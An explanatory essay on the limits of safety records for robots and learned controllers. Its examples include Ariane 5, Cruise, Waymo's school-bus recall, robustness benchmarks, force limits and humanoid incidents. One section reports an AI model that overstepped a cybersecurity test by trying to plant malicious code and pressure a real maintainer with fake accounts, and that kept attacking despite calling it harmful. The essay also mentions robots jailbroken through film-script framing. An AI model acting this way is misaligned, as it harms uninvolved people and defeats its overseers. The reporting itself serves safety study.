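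A weak belief that the new setting is no worse may also be useless. Salako and colleagues consider a car that moves from one city to another, where the company is 90% confident that the car meets a strict safety target in each. Being 80% confident that the second city is no worse gave no benefit over being less confident. The belief helped only when it was above the 90% confidence in the target.

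In the same calculations, once the clean record in the old city passes a certain length, extending it reduces confidence that the car is safe enough in the new city. This happens because the assessor has not ruled out that the car is extremely safe in the old city but just short of adequate in the new one. As clean miles accumulate in the old city, it becomes more believable that the car is extremely safe there, and so does the inadequate performance paired with it. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief, and advise assessors who find it absurd to check whether they have left out something they know. The belief is reasonable for the hospital robot, because an arm can be extremely safe among people who walk past it but dangerous among people who grab it.

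### Updates, repairs and retraining

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, accepts past service as evidence only for an identical system used under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this is too strict, because a small change can make a system much less reliable but rarely does. They would let an old version's record count for a new one if there is separate evidence that the new version is no worse. The assessor would also have to state how confident they are that it is no worse, preferably based on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse.

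This evidence can be stronger for some changes than for others. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop the arm, and stopping is always safe, then the new version can injure people only in situations where the old one would have injured them too, so its failure probability cannot be higher. Some doubt remains because stopping is not always safe. For example, an arm that freezes while a patient is leaning on it might trap a hand.

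A robot's safety record supports a weaker claim after a bug fix, because the fix can introduce a new fault. It supports an even weaker claim after the software is replaced with a new version by a better team, because good teams sometimes produce bad software.

Retraining a learned controller is harder to defend than fixing a bug in a programmed one. An engineer fixing a bug can change one rule and trace which other parts of the program depend on it. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout a neural network, and those numbers help determine how the robot moves in many situations, so teaching it to release a patient's hand may also change how it moves around a child.

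Suppose the maker retrains the hospital robot on examples of people grabbing the arm. The share of grabs that cause an injury falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10, but the robot now also injures 1 in 50,000 of the people who walk past, and the maker doesn't know this. The failure probability falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 980 on the ward, but it more than doubles in the outpatient building, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 45,000. The retrained robot would still have a 64% chance of completing another 20,000 encounters there without an injury, so the maker might not discover the problem for a long time.

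Some robots could keep learning while they work. The controller would then be slightly different in each encounter, and the safety record would cover a series of earlier controllers, not the one now in service. The operator can avoid this by collecting the experience but releasing changes only as numbered versions, after testing each one. Anyone arguing that the new version is no worse can then at least compare two definite versions.

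### Pooling records across a fleet

A company with many robots can pool their records. A hundred robots with 200 encounters each provide as much evidence as one robot with 20,000, if they all run the same software in the same conditions. Pooling also covers more kinds of situations, so the fleet may meet a grab that a single robot would not meet for years.

The pooled figure is still an average. Suppose 99 of the hundred robots work in outpatient buildings and one works on a ward, all equally busy. The fleet injures someone about once in 17,000 encounters. On the ward, the rate is 1 in 200, which patients there could not infer from the fleet average. When robots share software, a faulty update can affect the whole fleet within days.

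Fleet records are therefore much more useful when they are detailed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend recording the software version and the conditions at the time with each decision a safety monitor makes. An assessor could then pick out, for example, dry urban driving by day within a certain range of speeds under version 5.2. They also found that counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. For example, a robot arm's record might count unnecessary stops together with failures to stop for a person, although only the second kind of error injures people.

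### Ariane 5

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is the classic case of proven software failing in a new setting. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The official inquiry traced the failure to the inertial reference system, the unit that tracks a rocket's position and movement. Its software came largely from Ariane 4, where it had worked successfully.

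One part of that software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that could hold only smaller values. Engineers had protected some conversions against overflow but not this one, because on Ariane 4 the value could not get large enough to overflow. Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal velocity much faster, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

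In the formula, t for high horizontal velocity early in the flight was zero on Ariane 4 and one on Ariane 5. The chance of failure in that situation was one all along, so a thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault. The calculation that failed was not needed after lift-off on Ariane 5. Ariane 5's designers had kept it running because it had been useful on Ariane 4, and they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

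The inquiry found that nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's expected flight path, although a ground test could have revealed the fault. The engineers knew that the new rocket would fly differently, so they could have checked the effect in advance. Similarly, a hospital that moves a robot to a rehabilitation ward knows that the robot's conditions will change and can test it for them beforehand.

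### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). As a result, it kept driving when it should have made an emergency stop.

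Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes the sequence in more detail. The software could not recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian. It lost track of her after that collision, and when it began to reposition the car, it no longer took into account that the car had probably just run someone over. One camera had her legs partly in view, but the software did not detect that the car was dragging her.

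Pedestrians, collisions in the next lane and pulling over after a crash are all ordinary for a self-driving car, but this combination was rare. Moving the car, which would help after a minor bump, did further harm because a person was underneath. A company could collect many miles of safe driving, and even many well-handled minor crashes, without testing this combination. Koopman also points out that the company could have prevented the dragging without predicting the whole sequence. It could have required the car, after hitting a pedestrian, to wait until a person at a remote centre confirmed that it was safe to move.

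The law firm Quinn Emanuel separately reviewed what Cruise had told the authorities. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. A regulator's record that contained only the first impact would have left out the part of the accident from which engineers had most to learn.

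### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has a much longer record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, roughly 3 instead of about 58. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

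Waymo publishes these figures itself, but it takes its crash data from reports that federal rules require, and it adjusts the figures for human drivers to account for where its cars drive. Its record also includes enough crashes to estimate a rate, which makes it more informative than a short record with none. These figures are strong evidence about average safety on the roads where Waymo operates.

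During the same period, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American drivers must normally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo explained the problem in a recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known problem of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking it.

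An update to one part of the software had thus turned a harmless feature elsewhere into a defect. The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Every mile driven before the update was driven without this defect.

Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered its software fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The incidents continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading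 Student Passengers* (2026), describes how the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and no one was hurt.

The January incident had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo described in its recall. A robot can fail in the same kind of situation for several reasons, and fixing one leaves the others. The incident also shows that "the same robot" has to include the people who help run it, because a remote assistant's mistake can produce the same movement as a software fault.

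In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six violations.

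None of this contradicts the crash figures. Driving near stopped school buses makes up a very small part of the 271 million miles, so even a high failure rate there would barely change the average. The violations also would not have appeared in the figures, because Waymo's record includes only crashes and the company reported no collisions from the defect. They were near misses at worst, but they exposed children to a danger that the average does not measure.

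Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). How much that proves depends on how many stopped school buses its cars have met since then, and schools were closed for much of the summer. If the cars had met 3,000 and passed none illegally, the 3/n rule would put the violation rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If they had met only 30, the upper limit would be 1 in 10. A record of no citations is also weaker evidence than a record of no violations, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket.

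## Why learned controllers act differently in unfamiliar situations

The hospital example assumed that half of the patients who grab the arm get hurt, but a real hospital would not know that proportion before moving the robot. A learned controller has no written rules to check, and because of how training works, 20,000 good encounters of other kinds do little to establish how it will respond to a pull.

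### Many controllers fit the same examples

Imagine a toy controller that senses one number, how hard someone pulls on the arm, and outputs another, how many centimetres the arm moves back. The training examples cover pulls of 1, 2 and 3 units, and the arm should retreat by 1, 2 and 3 centimetres. The rule y = x fits them perfectly. So does this one:

y = x − 0.1(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The extra term is zero at all three examples. At a pull of 2.5, the two rules differ by less than half a millimetre. At a pull of 10, the first rule moves the arm back 10 centimetres, and the second moves it 40 centimetres forward, towards the patient. Replacing 0.1 with any other number gives another rule that fits all three examples perfectly.

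This is called underdetermination, which means that the training data do not fully determine the resulting controller. A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so it can fit the same examples in a vast number of ways. Training methods tend to produce smooth solutions, which is why learned controllers usually cope with inputs close to their examples, but the methods do not guarantee how controllers will handle distant inputs. More data of the same kind helps only partly. Another thousand examples between 1 and 3 would rule out this formula, but not a rule that follows y = x up to 3 and bends afterwards.

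### How small errors grow

A robot's movements also affect what it senses next. If the arm drifts a centimetre from the path its demonstrators took, the next camera image differs slightly from any in the training data, so the next movement is a little more likely to be wrong.

Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage, for controllers trained on an expert's demonstrations, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let ε be the chance that the controller departs from the expert's action at a given step, averaged over the situations the expert visits. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). If J is the expected total cost, then

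J(learned) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Over T steps, the chance that the robot makes a mistake is at most about Tε. After a first mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went, where ε does not measure its error rate. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, up to T of them, which gives the second T in T²ε. When a program labels T unrelated photographs, one wrong label does not change the next photograph, so its expected errors add up only to Tε.

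Suppose the hospital's arm receives ten commands a second and departs from what an expert would do once in 10,000 commands. The bound then allows an average of up to one more bad step than the expert would make in a ten-second task, and up to 100 more in a 100-second task. If one mistake did not lead to others, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1. The bound describes the worst case. Many robots do better, partly because human demonstrators wobble and correct themselves, which gives the controller examples of recovery. Still, a low error rate on recorded demonstrations is weak evidence of how a robot will perform on long tasks.

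In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger. The learned controller operates the robot, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, and the controller trains again on the original data plus these corrections. Its total shortfall relative to the expert then grows roughly in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake with limited loss of performance. A mistake that breaks someone's finger does not meet that condition, because the expert cannot undo the injury. The expert can also correct only the situations that arise, so somebody has to pull on the robot's arm during training for the controller to be taught how to respond.

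### Cues that coincide with the goal

If a bottle stands in the same spot in every demonstration, "reach for the bottle" and "reach for that spot" produce the same movements. A controller that has learned to reach for the spot will pass every test in which the bottle is there.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) documents this behavior in vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers tested the models on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. One instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and grasped the air. Replacing the instruction with a meaningless string of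 letters hardly changed the movement.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the object named in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, but kept the scene the same. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the original object. It moved competently towards the wrong target, which may be more dangerous near people than clumsiness. A hospital robot that had learned to close its gripper where the cup usually stands could close it on a patient's hand instead.

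### Robot models under changed conditions

Fei and colleagues tested ten models on LIBERO under seven kinds of change, one at a time. Three of the models had nearly equal scores under standard conditions. These are their success rates in per cent:

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Different camera view | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Different starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
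| Reworded instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Different lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Different background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Objects moved or added | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Noisy images | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |

The first row gives no indication of which model would fail when the camera moved. The drop in performance after a change of starting pose is also consistent with compounding error, because the arm begins the task in a position that the demonstrations did not start from. A patient who shoves the arm aside similarly puts it in an unfamiliar position.

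Good scores on reworded instructions were partly misleading. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks when the instruction was left blank, so it had apparently not been using the instructions.

Zhou and colleagues moved objects further and got worse results. OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 all scored above 90% on the standard tasks, which differ from the training tasks only by shifts too small to see. With objects in new positions, success rates fell to zero or nearly zero in most cases, though π0.5 kept 38% on one group of tasks. New combinations of familiar steps also caused failures. A model that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on consistently failed when a single instruction combined the two.

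A larger study, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026), shows that the problem persists. It ran seven models through 93,800 simulated attempts, with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed attempts and in 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of undisturbed attempts, but their rates fell to 57% and 50% with disturbances. Blocking part of the camera's view lowered success the most on average, and late execution of commands also lowered it for every model.

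Performance under mild disturbances did not reliably predict performance under strong ones. π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate under slight motion blur, but only 0.5% under strong blur. A different model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% throughout. Similarly, testing the hospital's robot arm with gentle tugs may not show what it will do when a patient hangs on it.

All these experiments were in simulation, and they counted unfinished tasks, not injuries; an arm that misses a bottle may harm no one. The scores show how often behaviour changes when conditions change, but a safety case would also need evidence of what the arm does when it fails.

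Drops in success rate measured in simulation seem to carry over to real robots to some extent. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five of their simulated tasks with a real arm and ran 20 trials of each under seven conditions. Simulation predicted the raw success rates only moderately well. It was better at predicting what share of the robot's normal success rate would remain after a change, with an average error of about 12 percentage points. They made this check with only one small model.

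### What the newest models have improved

On the LIBERO-Plus tests, the best of the ten original models succeeded 50% of the time when the arm started in a different pose. A model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 66%. It expresses movements relative to what the robot currently sees instead of in fixed room coordinates, so a shifted viewpoint or pose changes the required output less. It also reached 98% under changed lighting, which suggests that handling lighting changes is nearly a solved problem, at least in this simulator.

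Another recent model, evaluated in *RoboSeed* (2026), succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO attempts and in 80% of attempts across 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variations, without extra training on them. That is far better than most of the 2025 models, but it still failed about six times as often as under standard conditions. On simulated two-armed tasks, the success rate of the model in *E0.5* (2026) fell from 89% to 80% when the lighting, clutter, table height and wording changed.

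Tests on a real robot support the same conclusion. In *WLA³* (2026), the robot attempted six tasks with object positions, lighting and backgrounds that were not in its training. The new model succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 66% for π0.5 after training on the same demonstrations.

### Would the record have revealed the danger?

Premise 4 of the argument from a clean record is that a dangerous robot would already have shown itself. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the hospital's controller has learned to tighten its grip when someone pulls, and a 70% chance that it has learned to let go. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the dangerous version by

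P(record | dangerous version) / P(record | safe version)

If nobody pulled on the arm in 20,000 encounters, both versions would have produced the same record. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the engineer's estimate of the danger should stay at 30%.

A few relevant trials would change this quickly. If the dangerous version injures someone in half of all grabs, one harmless grab lowers the 30% to about 18%, and ten lower it to about 1 in 2,400. Those ten grabs would be stronger evidence than the 20,000 encounters, as long as they resembled what patients do.

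Supervision can hide a danger even when the trigger occurs. If an attendant walks beside the robot and prevents 19 out of 20 injuries by pulling people clear or pressing the stop button, the robot alone would cause 20 times as many injuries as were recorded. The hospital's 95% limit of 1.5 in 10,000 would then apply to the robot and the attendant together, and the limit for the robot alone would be 3 in 1,000. The hospital can avoid this mistake by counting each intervention as a failure.

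Public demonstrations often have this weakness. In 2026 a humanoid robot in Beijing ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes under the human world record. Barez points out that it followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it. The run was good evidence of speed and endurance but gave little indication of how the robot would move through a crowd.

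### Behaviour in tests and in use

A test can also mislead because a system may respond, without any intention to deceive, to whatever distinguishes the test from real use. For example, a controller may handle an instrumented dummy differently from a patient simply because their images differ.

The best-documented recent case involves software. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model went outside its assigned task and tried to slip malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which covers, among other things, whether the model's own judgements predicted its conduct.

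The researchers replayed the incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's working notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they described the attack as harmful. A plain instruction in the notes not to attack worked much better, though Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

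Earlier good conduct was an unreliable guide too. AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people. It explained, in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model overstepped in 9 of 43 runs. Someone who watched only five of those runs would have had about a 30% chance of seeing no overstepping.

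In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents and noted that it had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models. Those reports were warning signs, like near misses in a robot's record. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained one of the four incidents.

In 100 simulated scenarios, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

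Their evidence comes only from cybersecurity tasks, and they do not claim that it extends further. It applies least to a controller that only turns images into movements, because such a controller produces no stated opinions that its behavior could contradict. It is more relevant to robots that use a language model to plan. Barez and colleagues found that these robots readily refused a direct command to hit someone, but stopped refusing when a harmful request was presented as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for an explosive. A manufacturer that tested only direct commands would have seen the robots refuse every time.

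### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

One possible safeguard is for the robot to stop when it recognises that a situation is new. Engineers build novelty detectors for this purpose, usually in one of the following ways.

The network condenses each camera image into a list of numbers, and a distance detector measures how far the current list lies from those in the training data. For a single number z, the score could be |z − μ|/σ, where μ is the average in training and σ is the typical spread around it. A disagreement detector runs several controllers trained separately on the same data and raises an alarm when their outputs diverge. The two toy rules above would agree almost perfectly at a pull of 2.5 and differ by 50 centimetres at a pull of 10. A prediction detector forecasts the robot's next sensor readings and reacts to large errors, so it might detect a grab because the arm is not in the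 predicted position.

Each kind of detector can miss unfamiliar situations. The scene with the missing salad dressing looks almost the same as the training scene, so a distance detector could easily treat it as familiar. Controllers that have all learned the same wrong cue will agree with one another, so a detector that relies on disagreement would miss the error. A new combination of familiar things may also score as familiar.

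An unfamiliar situation is not necessarily dangerous. A different background can change most of the pixels in an image, but it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's performance by only 5 percentage points, while a different starting pose lowered it by 60. A detector that reacts mainly to appearance would raise many alarms over background changes that have little effect on performance.

Making the detector more sensitive reduces missed grabs but causes more false alarms. Suppose the detector on the ward catches 90% of grabs and also stops the robot in 1% of ordinary encounters. In 10,000 encounters with about 100 grabs, it would catch about 90 grabs, miss about 10, and stop the robot unnecessarily about 99 times. If staff get tired of the interruptions and make the detector less sensitive, it will miss more grabs. The hospital also needs evidence that the detector catches 90% of grabs on the ward, and the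 outpatient record cannot provide it.

Stopping can do harm even when the detector is right. An arm that freezes may trap a hand, and one that goes limp may drop a patient leaning on it. Backing away is safe in many encounters, but not if a sleeve has caught in the gripper. Choosing among these responses requires some understanding of the situation, which the controller may lack when the alarm goes off.

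Barez prefers protections that do not depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. These measures suit an arm that does not need to touch anyone, but on a rehabilitation ward the patient may be the one who enters the zone.

### Broad training and the comparison with people

Defenders of learned controllers can argue that a situation is new only relative to what the controller has learned, and that modern models learn from far more than one robot's demonstrations. The experiments give this some support. Morgan and colleagues compared π0.5, which had already been trained extensively on images and text from the web, with ACT, a small model trained only on the tasks in the study. Changes in appearance lowered ACT's success rate by about 29% on average, compared with 8% to 10% for π0.5. Under standard conditions, however,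 ACT did better, succeeding in 29% of one-armed and 45% of two-armed attempts, against 21% and 13% for π0.5. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 may generalize better than ACT but specialize less well.

Broad training probably helps a robot recognise things more than it helps it touch them. The web contains a great many pictures of patients, crutches and wet floors, but almost no recordings of the forces in a robot's joints when someone falls against it. Morgan and colleagues similarly note that the behaviour of the robot models they tested still depends on comparatively limited robot data. Broad training also makes it harder for a maker to say which situations are new to the robot, because nobody can easily list what the model has learned.

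A person's safety record is also limited evidence of how they will act in a new situation. A nurse who has worked on a ward for 20 years without an incident may never have had a patient collapse on top of her, so her employers can't tell from her record whether she would hold on, let go or freeze. But they also know roughly how other nurses have reacted, and that a person who feels a hand being crushed in their grip will usually let go without any training. A new robot model has no such history, although a large fleet could build one up.

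Employers also rehearse emergencies when routine work is poor evidence of how people will handle them. Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators no matter how many uneventful flights they have made, and hospital teams rehearse cardiac arrests. The equivalent for the hospital's robot would be to stage grabs with a dummy.

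## How a robot comes to use too much force, and what limits it

If engineers staged 300 grabs with an instrumented dummy, they would have 300 force readings from its hand. To judge which readings were excessive in the engineering sense, they would need to know how much force a hand can bear without pain or injury. That limit depends on the body part and on whether the person can pull away.

### Clamping, impact and the limits for each body part

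In clamping, or quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body against something, such as a bed rail, and the force lasts until the robot lets go. In a brief impact, or transient contact, the body part is free to recoil and the force ends in a fraction of a second.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, sets limits for both. It allows most body parts twice as much force in a brief impact as in clamping. These are some of its values, with the stiffness and effective mass it assigns to each part:

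| Body part | Clamping limit (newtons) | Brief-impact limit (newtons) | Stiffness (newtons per mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | none given | 75 | 4.4 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | none given | 150 | 4.4 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |

The limit for clamping a person's hand is 140 newtons (N), about the weight of 14 kilograms. The specification gives no limit for brief impacts to the head and tells designers to prevent contact there wherever they reasonably can.

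It also limits pressure, because the same force hurts more through a narrow edge than through a flat surface. For the back of the hand, the clamping limit is about 190 N per square centimetre. A force of 100 N is within the hand's force limit, but through an edge that touches only half a square centimetre it produces 200 N per square centimetre, which exceeds the pressure limit.

The pressure limits come from tests on 100 healthy adults, in which researchers pressed on 29 points of the body until the pressure began to hurt. These limits may be too high for a frail patient or a child. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes the specification's material on contact with people. That standard excludes medical robots and robots that serve the public, so the hospital would be using limits written for factories.

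### From force to speed

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, treat the hand as a spring with stiffness k. Compressing it until it pushes back with force F takes energy F²/(2k). A collision supplies at most ½mv², where v is the speed at which the robot and the hand approach each other and m is their combined effective mass:

m = 1/(1/m_person + 1/m_robot)

This is always less than the lighter of the two masses, because a light body part gets knocked away before it absorbs the whole blow. Setting the two energies equal at the permitted force gives the highest permitted speed:

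v = F/√(mk)

Suppose the moving parts of the hospital robot's arm weigh 20 kg and the arm carries a 2 kg tray. Under the specification, m_robot is half the moving mass plus the load, or 12 kg. With 0.6 kg for the hand, m is 0.57 kg. The stiffness is 75,000 N per metre and the brief-impact limit is 280 N, so the arm may hit the hand at up to 1.35 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace.

A hand resting against a bed rail cannot recoil, so m_person is in effect infinite, m is the full 12 kg, and the clamping limit of 140 N applies. The same energy argument gives a maximum speed of 0.15 metres per second, about a ninth of the earlier speed. A record consisting only of knocks to free hands would therefore provide little evidence about contact with trapped ones.

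### How ordinary control produces high force

Many robot arms use position control, in which the motors push in proportion to the distance between the arm and its target position. If the controller applies 5,000 N per metre, a hand that holds the arm 2 cm short of its target feels 100 N. If the target moves on and the distance grows to 5 cm, the hand feels 250 N.

Position controllers often add a second term that grows while the gap lasts, so that the arm can raise a heavy tray to exactly the right height. If this term adds 100 N per second at a gap of 2 cm, the force on a trapped hand passes 140 N after 0.4 seconds, even though nothing has moved. The controller is working as designed and responds to a patient's hand as it would to a heavy tray. In 20,000 encounters with nobody blocking the arm, the gap may never have exceeded a few millimetres.

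A robot that traps a person's hand has very little time to react. When the force reaches 140 N, the hand has compressed by less than 2 mm, a distance that an arm moving at 25 cm per second covers in under 8 milliseconds. The hospital's learned controller issues ten commands a second, so the arm travels 2.5 cm between one command and the next. Even a controller that had learned the right response to a trapped hand would often respond too late. Something faster has to limit the force, either the electronics below the learned controller or the mechanics of the arm.

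A robot on two legs can also hit people while trying to stay upright. Like a broom stood on end, it tips over unless something keeps correcting it. If its centre of mass is 70 cm above the floor, an uncorrected lean grows about two and a half times every quarter of a second, so the balancing controller has to make fast, strong corrections, such as a sudden step or a swing of the arms. The controller calculates these corrections using assumptions about where the feet touch the ground and what forces act on the body. Those assumptions are wrong when a child hangs on an arm or a strap holds the robot up. A correction can then increase the error, which triggers a still larger correction.

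A robot playing back a recorded dance moves its joints through a fixed series of angles, and it will continue when someone steps into its path unless a separate check stops it. This apparently happened at a shopping mall in Shaanxi, China, in March 2026. According to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, the robot hit a child in the face with its arm, failed to detect the child and kept dancing.

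### The Moscow chess robot

The chess robot that broke a seven-year-old's finger in 2022 made a fixed movement and clamped the finger. Video of the match showed the arm pinning the boy's finger for several seconds before adults freed him. The organisers, who had rented the robot, defended it by citing its earlier exhibitions.

Press reports did not describe the software in detail, but the arm was probably running a fixed program rather than a learned controller, because it had to finish its own move before the opponent could safely begin. The situation was not very new either, since a chess robot has a human hand over the board in every game and only the timing was unusual. The earlier exhibitions tested the robot's response to that timing only if other players had also reached in early, and the officials did not say how often that had happened. The boy would probably have been hurt much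 less if the arm had been unable to press hard.

### Kicks by humanoid robots

Videos of humanoid robots hitting people call for some caution because they may be staged. A widely shared clip of a Unitree G1 "attacking" people in China was a stunt by an Indonesian marketing team, as the Chinese outlet 新黄河's *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (2026) reported. The G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, is about four feet tall and weighs 77 pounds (35 kg).

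A clip posted on 25 December 2025 appears to show a real accident. A G1 was copying the punches and kicks of an engineer in a motion-capture suit, which records the wearer's movements, when it kicked him in the groin. Lam (2025), in *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*, writes that the robot mirrored the man's kick while both faced the same way. According to Notebookcheck, it had missed a turn but still carried out the next kick. Asia Business Daily reports an explanation that attributes the accident to the delay between recognising a movement and copying it. These accounts are compatible, since a late or missed turn would leave the robot facing the wrong way when it kicked.

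The Unitree G1 robot that kicked an engineer was copying his own kick as he operated it remotely. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* nevertheless calls this a malfunction of the AI. Learned software may have helped turn his movements into ones the robot could make without falling over. The test was set up so that he kicked beside a robot that kicked when he did. He was standing within reach of its leg, and any remote control has some delay.

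On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing a martial arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, kicked a boy in the abdomen. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as "likely" a G1 and reports that there were no clear barriers and that the exact cause has not been established. The boy was not seriously hurt, and his parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

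Accounts of what controlled the robot differ. The Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) reported the parents' complaint that staff were operating it. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* describes a pre-scripted routine and says the boy came too close. Both could be true, because robots like this usually combine remote control with pre-scripted moves, as TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* points out. An operator may therefore start a kick that then runs to its end. No account shows that a learned controller selected the kick. An operator should also expect children to stand close to a children's show.

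In an earlier incident, on 12 November 2025, a Unitree robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, took two steps forward, spun round and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four milk teeth. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that staff were controlling the robot and that the museum blamed an operator who had misjudged the safe distance. The family asked for the operator's training records and the robot's logs, but nine months later nobody had produced them. The case seems to have drawn wide attention only in August 2026, so the Urumqi operators may not have heard of it.

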